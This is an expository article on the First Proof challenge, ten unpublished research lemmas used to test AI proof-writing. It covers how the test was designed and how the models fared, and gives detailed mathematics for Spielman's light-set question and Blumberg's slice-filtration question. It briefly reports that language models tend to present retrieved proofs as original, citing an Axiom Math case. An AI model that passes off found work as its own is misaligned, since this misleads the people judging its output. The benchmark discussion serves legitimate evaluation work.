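# The ten First Proof problems and the research fields they came from

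## How the ten questions were collected and who supplied them

First Proof is a set of ten research questions in mathematics that eleven mathematicians made public in early February 2026. They had already answered every question but had published none of the answers. They wanted to find out whether an AI system, given only the question, could produce a correct proof. The name comes from baking, where the first proof is the stage in which the dough ferments as a single mass before the baker divides it into loaves. The ten questions were a first batch in that sense, and results of a second round, which The Washington Post covered, came later in the year.

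The project began with Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford, who told Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that the much-praised demonstrations of AI in mathematics did not match his own experience of the subject. He thinks companies favour results that can be measured automatically at scale, and recast research questions to suit their technology. Companies also sometimes offer mathematicians about $5,000 for each problem they write, and Abouzaid turned down such an offer in April 2025. He wanted "a broader, independent and public effort", he told The New York Times (2026) in an interview reproduced in The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). None of the project's eleven authors had ties to an AI company when the interview ran. Howlett's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (2026), in Scientific American, reports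 a related complaint from another team member, Daniel Spielman of Yale, that people at the companies that make the models write nearly all the papers about using them, and that the result reads a bit like advertising.

In early December 2025 the team met at the Simons Institute, a research centre for the theory of computing in Berkeley, to pool problems that its members had solved and not yet published. They had about 20 candidates and tried them on AI systems before settling on ten. A question qualified if it had come up naturally in the contributor's own research, if the contributor had already proved the answer, if the proof fitted into about five pages, and if the answer had not appeared in public. (The contributor is the team member who supplied the question, often with co-authors from outside the team.)

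Abouzaid said in the interview that the page limit was there because companies cap how much a model writes in one go, as quality drops beyond a certain length. A question with a twenty-page answer would partly have tested the cap. The team also avoided questions that depend on a picture. Models were notoriously bad at visual reasoning, and Abouzaid remarked that a team trying to defeat them would have asked that kind of question.

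The team tried candidate questions on AI systems before choosing the ten, which may have tilted the selection towards hard questions. It cannot have kept only the questions that models got wrong, since publicly available models answered two of the final ten correctly on the eve of the release. Some of the tilt was deliberate. Abouzaid told Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, that the team looked for problems needing some originality, beyond a recombination of standard techniques. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia had a similar aim for his own question, which he described in Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026) as a natural but non-trivial generalisation of something in the literature.

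### Why solved, unpublished lemmas

All ten questions come from lemmas, the small results that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. Journals seldom publish a lemma alone, so it usually stays in a draft until the paper or project it arose in is finished. First Proof uses lemmas from this period, when the author knows the answer but nobody else can look it up. Most of the lemmas were recent, but Spielman had proved his about a decade earlier, while working on a 2015 paper that turned out not to need it.

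The question should already be solved, mainly because somebody has to judge the answers. A contributor who has a proof knows that the question has an answer, roughly how long the argument is, and where the difficulty lies. The team would learn very little from a failed attempt at an open problem, since the problem might have no short proof.

The answers were kept unpublished because language models are very good at finding existing work. Howlett notes that they tend to find forgotten proofs and present them as original, and cites a recent proof from the start-up Axiom Math that turned out to be a misrepresented literature search. But keeping an answer unpublished does not ensure that models have nothing to find. Tamara Kolda, who contributed Question 10 and runs the consultancy MathSci.ai, has seen models find a known solution even when it was in different terminology or scattered over several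 sources. The main idea of the best AI answer to her own question was already in an older paper. For Question 1, a short sketch of a proof was already on the homepage of its contributor, Martin Hairer. Howlett reports that a proof nearly identical to the one for Question 9 already existed, while Joe Kileel, who supplied that question, calls it a variant of a theorem he had published with two colleagues in 2024. So for at least three of the ten questions, useful material was available for a model to find. The set therefore separates invention from retrieval only roughly, and a reader has to check how much of each answer was already available.

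Lauren Williams of Harvard, in the interview in The Star, divides mathematical research into choosing a big question that will guide a field, building a framework that breaks it into manageable pieces, and proving the pieces. First Proof covers only the proving, because proofs can be scored, while nobody would know how to mark a new research direction proposed by a model. Abouzaid thinks most of the creative work lies in what First Proof leaves out. He says mathematicians tend to value a result for the new questions it raises, and can even find the solution of a conjecture disappointing if it leaves nothing more to ask.

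A specialist had already decided that each of the ten statements was worth proving, and had cut it down to a manageable size, before a model received it. Hairer's question, for example, is a simplified version of a result from a longer paper he is preparing. Howlett compares the problems to those a mathematician might give a talented graduate student. Kolda, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, says they call for at least a graduate student with specialised knowledge. A perfect score would put an AI system at about that level for one kind of task, but would not show whether it could have thought of the project.

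### Encryption and release

The team encrypted its own proofs, the reference solutions, and posted them online on 5 February 2026. The questions went public the same day, according to the Harvard Gazette. Encryption kept the proofs out of web searches and training data for the eight days when anybody could try the questions. It also fixed the answers in advance, so nobody could suspect the team of adjusting a solution after seeing the models' attempts. The proofs became readable just before midnight on 13 February, which is why some accounts give the 14th.

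Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues then published the reference solutions in *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (2026), with remarks on the best AI answers they had obtained. The second version of the First Proof paper, from March, also contains the solutions, in the same wording as the encrypted files. The solutions vary a good deal. The one for Question 7 is about a page of dense argument, the one for Question 5 is an excerpt from a paper in progress, and Abouzaid expanded his solution to Question 8 from a short motivating discussion in a draft.

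### The internal tests

On 4 and 5 February, just before the release, the team ran the ten questions on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which it considered among the best systems available to the public. It used two prompts. In one, the team told the model that the question was at research level and had an answer, which might not appear on the internet. It asked the model to do its best to produce a complete answer in LaTeX (the typesetting format that mathematicians use) that met the standards of rigour and scholarship in published mathematics. The other prompt was nearly the same, but it left out the remark about the internet and included an instruction to reason the answer through instead of searching the web.

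In each attempt, the model answered once, and nobody replied to correct a mistake or ask it to fill a gap. This matters because an expert conversing with a model can contribute a good deal of the mathematics in its answer, and Williams asked Howlett how anyone could then tell the human's contribution from the AI's. The contributors looked at more than one run and commented on the best answer to their own question.

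The models produced correct answers to Questions 9 and 10 and to none of the others. Blumberg attributed this to those two questions being the closest to work already in the literature, which fits what Kolda and Kileel found about their own questions. The count includes only complete, correct proofs, and the eight failures differed widely. Abouzaid judged that the errors in the best answers to his question could be repaired with long calculations. Blumberg said he would have considered the answers to his question a good start from a graduate student. On Question 6, GPT-5.2 Pro's response contained no proof, only a statement that it could not answer and a correct upper bound on the constant in question.

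Hairer noticed that the models went into great detail on the easy parts but were brief at the crux, where an argument would jump to its conclusion with a "therefore". This makes such answers tiresome to check. In one response Williams received, the model kept presenting a final solution, finding a problem with it and starting again, without end.

These were small trials, and each contributor judged the answers to their own question. Kolda also revised her problem statement after disappointing early results, adding more explicit instructions to give the AI a better chance. The tests are best read as a record of what two products did without help in one week of February 2026. The products' failures on individual questions are often more informative than the total, because they tend to show which step of a proof is hard.

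### Contributors, fields and answers

Ten of the eleven authors contributed one question each. The eleventh, Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin, contributed none, although The Star and Howlett both give the impression that every author did. Kolda names Ward as one of the project's four leaders, with Abouzaid, Williams and Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley. The other authors are Blumberg, Kolda, Spielman, Kileel (also at Austin), Hairer (EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London), Paul Nelson (Aarhus) and Shmuel Weinberger (Chicago).

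The First Proof paper lists nine fields for the ten questions. Nine of the questions match a listed field fairly clearly, but Question 4 has no obvious match. It concerns polynomials whose roots are all real, and the closest field is finite free probability, a young subject that applies ideas from the theory of large random matrices to polynomials.

| No. | Contributor | Outside co-authors | Field | Type of question | Answer |
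|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Martin Hairer | Jacopo Peroni | Stochastic analysis | Yes/no | No |
| 2 | Paul Nelson | None | Representation theory | Yes/no | Yes |
| 3 | Lauren Williams | Houcine Ben Dali | Algebraic combinatorics | Construct | Yes: a random process of particles moving round a ring |
| 4 | Nikhil Srivastava | Jorge Garza Vargas, Zack Stier | No obvious label (finite free probability) | Yes/no | Yes, for polynomials of every degree |
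| 5 | Andrew Blumberg | Michael Hill, Tyler Lawson | Algebraic topology | Define and characterise | A definition, and a numerical test to apply to each subgroup |
| 6 | Daniel Spielman | None | Spectral graph theory | Yes/no | Yes; the constant 1/42 works |
| 7 | Shmuel Weinberger | Sylvain Cappell, Min Yan | Lattices in Lie groups | Yes/no | No |
| 8 | Mohammed Abouzaid | None | Symplectic geometry | Yes/no | Yes |
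| 9 | Joe Kileel | Daniel Miao, Gilad Lerman | Tensor analysis | Construct | Yes: certain 5 × 5 determinants |
| 10 | Tamara Kolda | Johannes Brust | Numerical linear algebra | Design an algorithm | An iterative method that avoids building the largest matrices |

Nelson wrote his reference solution alone, but a more precise form of the result will appear in joint work with Subhajit Jana. The types in the table are approximate. Questions 3 and 9 are phrased as yes/no questions about whether something exists, but the natural way to answer yes is to give an example. A random guess would be right half the time on the six plain yes/no questions, so a correct yes or no gets no credit without a proof. Question 10 is the most open-ended. Many algorithms could count as an answer, and some are better than others, so an AI answer was able to improve on the contributor's own.

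### Five concepts that recur

A group is a collection of operations that can be done in succession and undone. The rotations that bring a square back onto itself, by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, form a group because any two in succession amount to one of the four, and each can be reversed. Doing the half turn twice is the same as doing nothing. Mathematicians call an element torsion if repeating it some number of times brings everything back to the start, and the difficulty in Question 7 comes entirely from elements like the half turn. Questions 2 and 5 are also about groups.

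A matrix turns vectors into other vectors and usually changes their direction. A nonzero vector that stays on its own line is an eigenvector, and the factor by which the matrix multiplies it is an eigenvalue. Take the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The symmetric matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. A symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues is called positive semidefinite, so A is positive semidefinite. Equivalently, xᵀAx is never negative for any vector x. With x = (a, b), it equals 2a² + 2ab + 2b², which is the sum of squares a² + b² + (a + b)². Mathematicians use this property to compare matrices somewhat as they compare numbers, saying that M is at most N if N − M is positive semidefinite. Question 6 is about such a comparison, and positive semidefinite matrices also appear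 in the proof for Question 4.

A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point. The standard example is the surface of the Earth. A flat map works well for a town, but no flat map can show the whole globe without cutting or distorting it. The globe's surface is also closed, meaning that it is finite and has no edge. Question 7 is about which groups can belong to closed manifolds of a certain kind. The surface of a cube is also a manifold if bending is allowed, but it is not smooth at its edges and corners. Question 8 is about removing such creases under a strict geometric constraint.

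A probability measure assigns every event a number between 0 and 1, so that the probabilities of non-overlapping events add up and the total is 1. Two measures are equivalent if they agree about which events have probability zero. A fair die, which gives each face probability 1/6, is equivalent to a loaded die that can still land on every face, but not to one that always lands on six. Question 1 is whether two particular measures are equivalent when each outcome is an extremely rough function on a three-dimensional space. Question 3 also needs probability, for the long-run behaviour of a random process.

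A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A black-and-white photograph is a matrix, with one index for the row and one for the column. A colour photograph needs a third index for red, green or blue, so it is a tensor with three indices. In the simplest tensors, each entry is a product of one number per index, as in a multiplication table, where the entry in row i and column j is i times j. Nonzero tensors of this kind are called rank-one tensors. Questions 9 and 10 both depend on describing a large tensor with much less data, built from rank-one pieces.

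The official numbering of the questions follows no evident principle. The sections below order them by the date of the published work that each most directly builds on, earliest first: 6, 5, 2, 7, 4, 9, 1, 10, 3, 8. The first is Spielman's question, left over from 2015, and the last is Abouzaid's, which belongs to a theory he is still developing.

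## Spielman's graph theory question, left over from a 2015 paper (Question 6)

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. Daniel Spielman asks whether every graph, however dense, contains a large set of vertices whose internal edges make up only a small part of the graph. He measures "a small part" by comparing two matrices, because counting edges is too crude for his purposes.

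### The Laplacian of a graph

The Laplacian $L$ of a graph has one row and one column for each vertex. The diagonal entry for a vertex is the number of edges at it. The entry for two different vertices is −1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not. For three vertices in a row, with an edge from $a$ to $b$ and another from $b$ to $c$, it is

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we put a number on each vertex and collect the numbers in a vector $x$, then $x^TLx$ is $(x_a-x_b)^2+(x_b-x_c)^2$. In any graph, it is the sum, over all edges, of the squared difference between the two ends. If the edges have weights, each square is multiplied by its edge's weight. A sum of squares is never negative, so every Laplacian is positive semidefinite. If $x$ is 1 on some set of vertices and 0 everywhere else, the sum is the number of edges that lead out of the set, so the Laplacian determines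 the size of every cut through the graph.

Spectral graph theory draws conclusions about a graph from the eigenvalues of matrices like this one. For instance, the number of zero eigenvalues is the number of separate pieces in the graph, and a second eigenvalue close to zero means that the graph nearly splits in two. In *A sharp higher-order Cheeger inequality*, Li (2026) proved a version of the second statement for $k$ pieces. The conductance of a set of vertices is the weight of the edges leaving the set divided by the total degree of its vertices, so a well-separated set has low conductance. Li showed that every graph has $k$ disjoint sets whose conductances are all at most a constant times $\sqrt{\lambda_k\log(k+1)}$, where $\lambda_k$ is the $k$th eigenvalue of a rescaled Laplacian.

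### Light sets

Take a set $S$ of vertices and delete every edge that does not have both ends in $S$, keeping all the vertices. Let $L_S$ be the Laplacian of what remains. The set $S$ is ε-light if $\epsilon L-L_S$ is positive semidefinite, which means that for every choice of numbers $x$ on the vertices,

$$\sum_{\text{edges inside }S}(x_s-x_t)^2\;\le\;\epsilon\sum_{\text{all edges}}(x_s-x_t)^2 .$$

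If no edge joins two vertices of $S$, the left side is zero. Mathematicians call such a set independent, and the independent sets are exactly the 0-light ones. Some graphs have no large independent set. In a complete graph, where every pair of vertices has an edge, an independent set can contain at most one vertex. Light sets may contain some edges, so even dense graphs might have large ones. In the solution he wrote for Abouzaid and colleagues, Spielman remarks that he might have called the property "spectral independence" if the term had not already been in use.

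Question 6 is whether there is a single constant $c>0$ such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every graph on $n$ vertices has an ε-light set of at least $c\epsilon n$ vertices.

Setting $x$ to 1 at one vertex of $S$ and 0 elsewhere shows that if $S$ is ε-light, at most a fraction ε of the edges at that vertex can stay inside $S$. This condition is much weaker than lightness, which also requires that at most a fraction ε of the edges across any cut lie inside $S$, even when the cut separates huge parts of the graph. For example, suppose two complete graphs of 100 vertices each are joined by a single edge, and $S$ consists of the two ends of that edge. Each vertex in $S$ has 100 edges, only one of which stays in $S$. But if $x$ is 1 on one of the complete graphs and 0 on the other, only the joining edge contributes to either sum, so the two sums are equal and $S$ is not ε-light for any ε below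 1.

Two examples show how large $c$ could be. In a complete graph on $n$ vertices, $x^TLx$ is $n$ times the sum of the squares of the entries whenever the entries add up to zero. For entries placed only on a set $S$ of $k\ge 2$ vertices, the corresponding factor is $k$, so $S$ is ε-light exactly when $k\le\epsilon n$. With 100 vertices and ε equal to 0.1, $S$ can have at most ten vertices. No theorem could therefore guarantee more than about $\epsilon n$ vertices in general, which is why the question includes a factor of ε.

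The other example is a graph made of $n/2$ separate edges. If $S$ contains both ends of an edge, setting $x$ to 1 at one end and 0 everywhere else makes the two sums equal again. So $S$ can contain at most one end of each edge, and therefore at most $n/2$ vertices. Letting ε approach 1 shows that $c$ cannot exceed 1/2. Wolz and Althöfer published this argument in *On the Stability Constant for ε-light Vertex Subsets* (2026) a few days after the question came out, while the solution was still encrypted.

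### The proof

The answer is yes, and Spielman's proof gives $c=1/42$ for both the unweighted graphs in the question and weighted graphs. He builds $S$ one vertex at a time. Nearly all of the proof shows that there is always a suitable vertex to add.

The proof begins with a change of coordinates. Lightness compares $L_S$ with $L$, and it would be easier to compare it with the identity matrix. Spielman therefore multiplies every Laplacian on both sides by $L^{\dagger/2}$, the square root of the pseudo-inverse of $L$. (A Laplacian sends constant vectors to zero and so has no ordinary inverse. The pseudo-inverse undoes $L$ on everything else.) Write

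$$\widetilde L_S=L^{\dagger/2}L_SL^{\dagger/2}.$$

Then $S$ is ε-light exactly when no eigenvalue of $\widetilde L_S$ is larger than ε. In these coordinates, the Laplacian of the whole graph has only the eigenvalues 0 and 1, and it is a sum of small positive semidefinite matrices, one for each edge.

The trace of an edge's matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is the edge's leverage score. If the edges are wires, the leverage score is the edge's weight times the effective resistance between its ends. The edge joining the two complete graphs above scores 1, the maximum, because current has no other route. An edge in a complete graph on $n$ vertices scores $2/n$. The scores of all the edges in a graph add up to less than $n$, no matter how many edges there are, which lets the proof treat dense and sparse graphs alike.

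Adding a vertex to $S$ brings in all its edges to vertices already there, which pushes the eigenvalues of $\widetilde L_S$ up. Keeping an eye on the largest eigenvalue is not enough, since many others might be crowding just beneath it, ready to cross ε at the next step. Spielman controls the whole crowd with a barrier function, a device from "Twice-Ramanujan Sparsifiers", a paper he wrote with Joshua Batson and Nikhil Srivastava, the contributor of Question 4. Fix a ceiling $u$ above all the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ and let

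$$\Phi^u_\sigma(S)=\sum_{i=1}^{\sigma}\frac{1}{u-\lambda_i}.$$

A term grows without bound as its eigenvalue approaches the ceiling. As long as the sum stays bounded, no eigenvalue can get very close to the ceiling, and only a few can be fairly close.

In the original method the sum runs over all $n$ eigenvalues. Spielman includes only the $\sigma$ largest, where $\sigma$ is the number of vertices he intends to add, $\epsilon n/42$ rounded down. While $S$ is small, nearly all the eigenvalues of $\widetilde L_S$ are zero, and each zero would still add $1/u$ to the full sum. With a ceiling of $\epsilon/2$, the full sum would start at $2n/\epsilon$, far too high for the rest of the argument. The shortened sum starts at $\sigma/(\epsilon/2)$, which is at most $n/21$ whatever $\epsilon$ is.

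He starts with one vertex and a ceiling of $\epsilon/2$, then raises the ceiling by $\delta=21/n$ each time he adds a vertex. After $\sigma$ additions, the ceiling is at most $\epsilon$. If the barrier function has stayed at or below $n/21$ throughout, every eigenvalue is below the ceiling, so $S$ is an $\epsilon$-light set of $\sigma+1$ vertices, as required.

He also keeps $\ell(S)$, the total leverage score of the edges between $S$ and the rest of the graph, at most $4|S|$ throughout. So each new vertex $t$ has to meet both a leverage condition and a barrier condition.

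The leverage condition is that $t$ increases $\ell(S)$ by at most 4. Let $T$ be the set of vertices outside $S$. The normalised Laplacian of the edges inside $T$ has at most $|T|-1$ nonzero eigenvalues, none larger than 1, so the leverage scores of these edges add up to less than $|T|$. Each edge has two ends, so the total score of the edges joining a vertex of $T$ to other vertices of $T$ is below 2 on average. Fewer than half the vertices can therefore have a total above 4, so more than half the candidates meet the condition.

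For the barrier condition, raising the ceiling makes the barrier function smaller, and adding the edges of $t$ makes it larger. Spielman needs the net change to be zero or negative. Let $\widetilde L_{S,t}$ be the normalised Laplacian of the edges between $t$ and $S$, let $M=(u+\delta)I-\widetilde L_S$, and let $\mathrm{Tr}_\sigma$ stand for the sum of the $\sigma$ largest eigenvalues. Adding $t$ is safe if

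$$U(S,t)=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}_\sigma(M^{-2}\widetilde L_{S,t})}{\Phi^u_\sigma(S)-\Phi^{u+\delta}_\sigma(S)}+\mathrm{Tr}_\sigma(M^{-1}\widetilde L_{S,t})<1 .$$

The fraction roughly compares the damage from the new edges with the room gained by raising the ceiling. The other term ensures that no eigenvalue jumps over the ceiling in one step. Spielman adapted this criterion from a paper by Marcel de Carli Silva, Nicholas Harvey and Cristiane Sato, who had adapted it from Spielman's paper with Batson and Srivastava.

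Checking the criterion for a particular vertex would be hopeless in an unknown graph, so he adds up $U(S,t)$ over all the candidates. The total is at most

$$\frac{5}{\delta}+5\cdot\frac{n}{21}=\frac{10n}{21}.$$

Each 5 in this bound is 1 + 4. The 1 covers the directions in which the edges inside $S$ already act, and it holds because all the edges leaving $S$ together amount to at most the identity matrix. The 4 covers the remaining directions, where the only available control is the bound $\ell(S)\le4|S|$, and the proof tracks leverage scores only to get that control.

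At least $41n/42$ vertices lie outside $S$, so the average of $U$ is at most 20/41. Since $U$ is never negative, at least half the candidates have a value of at most twice that bound, or 40/41, which is below 1. More than half the candidates meet the leverage condition, so the two groups overlap. Spielman adds a vertex that meets both conditions to $S$.

The figure of 40/41 leaves only a small margin. *Light Sets of Vertices with an Improved Universal Constant* (2026), a note written by ChatGPT, points out that any number above 20.5 can replace 21 in the proof, which gives every constant below 1/41 but nothing better.

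### What the lemma was for

Spielman proved the lemma while working on fast solvers for linear equations. Lee, Peng and Spielman (2015), in *Sparsified Cholesky Solvers for SDD linear systems*, studied systems $Mx=b$ in which $M$ is a Laplacian or a closely related matrix. (SDD stands for symmetric diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.) These systems arise in computing maximum flows through networks, in machine learning with few labelled examples, and in solving certain differential equations in physics and engineering. They can have millions of unknowns, so it matters whether running time grows in proportion to the input size or to its cube.

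The textbook method, Gaussian elimination, quickly makes a sparse graph dense. Eliminating an unknown removes a vertex but joins all its neighbours to one another, so removing a vertex with 100 neighbours can add 4,950 edges. One remedy is a spectral sparsifier, a graph with far fewer edges, suitably reweighted, for which $x^TLx$ is nearly the same as before for every $x$. Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that every graph has one. According to *Spectral Sparsification via Bounded-Independence Sampling* (2020), sparsifiers were a key part of their solver, the first to run in nearly linear time. Batson, Spielman and Srivastava then used the barrier method to reduce the number of edges to a constant times $n$, for any fixed accuracy.

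Lee and colleagues eliminate a block of vertices at once, sparsify what is left, and repeat until few vertices remain. For this to be fast, the block's part of the matrix must be easy to invert, so they look for a large block whose part is close to diagonal. An independent set's part is exactly diagonal, but the independent sets that a sparse graph is sure to contain are too small. Using them would take too many rounds, and the errors from repeated sparsification could add up to too much.

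A light set seems well suited to this step. Spielman says only that the lemma would have led to "interesting variants of some results" in the paper, without saying which, but the choice of block is the most likely place for it. The solver needs only the much weaker, vertex-by-vertex condition from earlier, that each vertex in the block has at most a fraction $1/(1+\alpha)$ of its total edge weight inside the block, for some fixed number $\alpha$. Even the two ends of the edge joining the complete graphs satisfy it. Such a block is very easy to find. The solver picks $n/(4(1+\alpha))$ vertices at random and discards those that violate the condition. With probability at least one half, at least half of them remain, and if they do not, the solver tries again.

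With $\alpha=4$, the value used in the paper's main construction, the random method yields a set containing at least 1/40 of the vertices. A light set with $\varepsilon=1/5$ would satisfy the same condition, but Spielman's lemma guarantees only 1/210 of the vertices, and his greedy construction is much slower than drawing vertices at random. The lemma was probably dropped for these reasons.

In the rest of the solver, a few terms of a power series approximate the inverse of the block. Each round removes at least a fortieth of the vertices, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Lee and colleagues proved that every such matrix has an approximate factorisation with a number of nonzero entries proportional to $n$. Computing the factorisation takes longer than using it to find a rough solution, which takes time proportional to $n$. Repeated corrections then make the solution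 as accurate as one likes. The work grew into a 2016 paper with Rasmus Kyng and Sushant Sachdeva as additional co-authors.

### The internal tests and later work

The barrier method was already well known when the team tested the models. According to Quanta Magazine's *'Outsiders' Crack 50-Year-Old Math Problem* (2015), Spielman described his sparsification problem in 2008 to Gil Kalai, who saw a connection with the Kadison–Singer problem, a question about the foundations of quantum physics that had been open for almost 50 years. Spielman, Srivastava and Adam Marcus eventually solved it with a more elaborate barrier argument. Barrier terms also appear in *Kadison–Singer in Deterministic Polynomial Time* (2026).

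Neither model solved Question 6. According to Spielman's comments in Abouzaid and colleagues, Gemini 3 Deep Think produced a purported proof with some correct statements but a very vague account of how to finish. He thinks the approach probably can't be repaired. Instead of a proof, GPT-5.2 Pro gave an upper bound of 1/2, which is the easy half of the problem, as the example with separate edges shows.

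One obstacle is that the problem requires choosing vertices rather than edges. In sparsification, each edge can be kept, discarded or reweighted separately. Adding a vertex to $S$ brings in all its edges to vertices chosen earlier, so the effect of adding it depends on the choices already made. The standard method therefore needs a new idea. Spielman's was to shorten the barrier sum and track leverage scores. Among the public attempts, a proof that colours the vertices also works, and gave a constant of 1/256. *Milking the pages 31–34 proof for First Proof Q6* (2026) improved this to 1/20 by retuning the proof's parameters, and *Milking the pp. 31–34 proof for Question 6* improved it to 3/40.

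The best possible constant is still unknown, but it lies between 3/40 and 1/2. Wolz and Althöfer reduced the case of 1/2 to a hypothesis about selecting subsets of matrices. They also showed that the hypothesis fails for positive semidefinite matrices in general, so a proof using this reduction would have to rely on a property specific to Laplacians. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a use for the lemma. Google DeepMind's *First Proof, Theorem 6* states the question in the language of the proof checker Lean, without a proof.

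## Blumberg's algebraic topology question, extending a 2018 theorem (Question 5)

Andrew Blumberg's question, like Spielman's, extends a published method to a setting it did not cover. He asks solvers to define a slice filtration adapted to a given transfer system, then state and prove a test for where an object lies in that filtration. Slice filtrations and transfer systems come from equivariant homotopy theory, the study of shapes on which a group of symmetries acts.

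### Spectra and their fixed points

Homotopy theory treats two shapes as the same if a suitable continuous deformation turns one into the other. Suspension, a basic operation in the field, turns a sphere of dimension $k$ into a sphere of dimension $k+1$. A spectrum is a generalised space for which suspension has an inverse. Its $k$th homotopy group records the ways of mapping a $k$-dimensional sphere into it, up to deformation, where $k$ can be negative. A spectrum is $n$-connective if all its homotopy groups below dimension $n$ are zero, and the largest such $n$ is its connectivity. For example, the sphere $S^n$ has connectivity $n$.

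Now let a finite group $G$ act. For example, the two-element group $C_2$ can act on the ordinary sphere by reflecting it in the plane of the equator. The fixed points of this action form the equator, which is a circle. Each subgroup $H$ of $G$ has its own set of fixed points. For spectra, the corresponding construction is the geometric fixed points $\Phi^H$, which turn a spectrum with a $G$-action into an ordinary spectrum. Applied to a sphere, $\Phi^H$ gives the sphere of points fixed by $H$. The reflected sphere therefore has connectivity 2, while its $C_2$-geometric fixed points have connectivity 1.

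### The Kervaire invariant problem

The slice filtration became prominent through a problem about manifolds. A framed manifold sits in a higher-dimensional flat space with a continuous choice of perpendicular directions at every point. In dimensions 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on, its Kervaire invariant is 0 if cutting and regluing can turn it into something equivalent to a sphere, and 1 if not. William Browder proved in the 1960s that the value 1 is possible only in dimensions of the form $2^{j+1}-2$. Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel (2009), in *On the non-existence of elements of Kervaire invariant one*, ruled out every case from $j=7$ upwards, which left only dimension 126 undecided. Lin, Wang and Xu (2024), in *On the Last Kervaire Invariant Problem*, proved with the help of extensive computer calculation that the value 1 occurs in dimension 126. The complete list of dimensions where it occurs is 2,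 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126.

Hill and colleagues constructed a cohomology theory $\Omega$, which gives a group $\Omega^i$ for every integer $i$, with three properties:

- For $j>2$, a manifold of Kervaire invariant one would produce a nonzero element of $\Omega^{2-2^{j+1}}$.
- The groups repeat every 256 steps.
- The groups $\Omega^1$, $\Omega^2$ and $\Omega^3$ are zero.

When $j$ is at least 7, $2^{j+1}$ is a multiple of 256, so the nonzero element would have to lie in a copy of $\Omega^2$, which is impossible. When $j$ is 6, the relevant group is $\Omega^{-126}$, a copy of $\Omega^{130}$, and the argument gives no contradiction.

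The slice filtration gave them the three zero groups. The usual way to take a spectrum apart is the Postnikov tower, whose layers each contain homotopy in a single dimension. It detects dimension using spheres on which the group does nothing, whereas the slice tower uses spheres that the group moves. For a subgroup $K$, one such sphere consists of a space with one coordinate for each element of $K$, together with a point at infinity, and $K$ acts by permuting the coordinates. This sphere has dimension $|K|$, the number of elements of $K$, and using $m$ copies of the coordinates gives a sphere of dimension $m|K|$. For the spectrum from which $\Omega$ comes, the layers of the slice tower, called slices, are very simple. The odd slices vanish, and a short calculation with the even ones gives the three zero groups.

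In *On categories of slices* (2017), Wilson traces the idea to Dan Dugger, who defined such a filtration for $C_2$ to study a version of K-theory.

### The Hill–Yarnall criterion

A spectrum is slice $n$-connective if it can be built from these symmetric spheres, in dimensions $n$ and above, using the standard gluing operations. This used to be awkward to check, because it required either constructing the spectrum this way or showing that every map from it to any spectrum in a certain class was trivial.

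Hill and Yarnall found a much easier test in *A new formulation of the equivariant slice filtration with applications to $C_p$-slices* (2017, journal publication 2018). A spectrum $E$ is slice $n$-connective exactly when, for every subgroup $H$, the connectivity of $\Phi^H(E)$ is at least $n/|H|$. The test requires only ordinary connectivity. For a sphere with a linear action, this means finding the dimension of the part that each $H$ fixes. Earlier papers needed considerable work to make the same comparison. Hill and Yarnall used the test to give explicit formulas for all the slices when $G$ is cyclic of odd prime order.

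Their theorem concerns the "regular" slice filtration, which John Ullman introduced and which differs slightly from the original in its choice of spheres. Blumberg's question generalises this version. The criterion is now a routine tool. *Burklund-Lin-Wang-Xu Methods in the Cofiber-of-Tau Formalism and Applications to Equivariant Slice Differentials* (2026), for example, recalls it alongside the definition of the filtration.

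### Norms and transfer systems

The regular slice filtration uses the symmetric spheres of every subgroup. Blumberg wanted a version that uses only some of those spheres, chosen according to which multiplications are available.

For a simple example of the multiplications in question, let $C_2$ act on the complex numbers by conjugation. The product of $z$ and its conjugate is always a real number, which conjugation fixes. Such a product is called a norm. It multiplies all the copies of something that a group permutes, and the result has a larger symmetry group. Hill and colleagues needed a norm for their proof, where they multiplied four copies of a $C_2$-spectrum to get a spectrum with an action of the eight-element cyclic group.

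In ordinary algebra, commutativity is enough to make the product of $z$ and its conjugate symmetric. In homotopy theory, multiplication is commutative only up to deformation, and the deformations need not respect the group action. So a ring spectrum can have a commutative multiplication and still lack some norms. Hill and Hopkins showed that localisation, a standard way of discarding part of a spectrum's information, does not always preserve norms. *Operadic multiplications in equivariant spectra, norms, and transfers* (Blumberg and Hill, 2013) starts from this result.

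To keep track of the possibilities, Blumberg and Hill introduced $N_\infty$ operads. An operad is a collection of spaces whose $n$th space parametrises operations with $n$ inputs, and an $N_\infty$ operad describes a commutative multiplication and a particular set of norms. These are large topological objects, but up to equivalence each is determined by a finite combinatorial object called a transfer system. Blumberg, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Homotopical Combinatorics*, credit this classification to several groups of authors.

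A transfer system $\mathcal O$ is a relation on the subgroups of $G$, where $K\to H$ means that the norm from $K$ to $H$ is available. It is a partial order, so $H\to H$ always holds, and $J\to K$ and $K\to H$ together give $J\to H$. It has three further properties:

- If $K\to H$, then $K$ is contained in $H$.
- Conjugating both subgroups by an element of $G$ preserves the relation.
- If $K\to H$ and $J$ is any subgroup of $H$, then $K\cap J\to J$.

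The group $C_2$ has two transfer systems, one with the norm from the trivial subgroup $e$ and one without, and $C_4$ has five. For cyclic groups of prime power order, the counts are the Catalan numbers, which also count binary trees.

### The definition and the theorem

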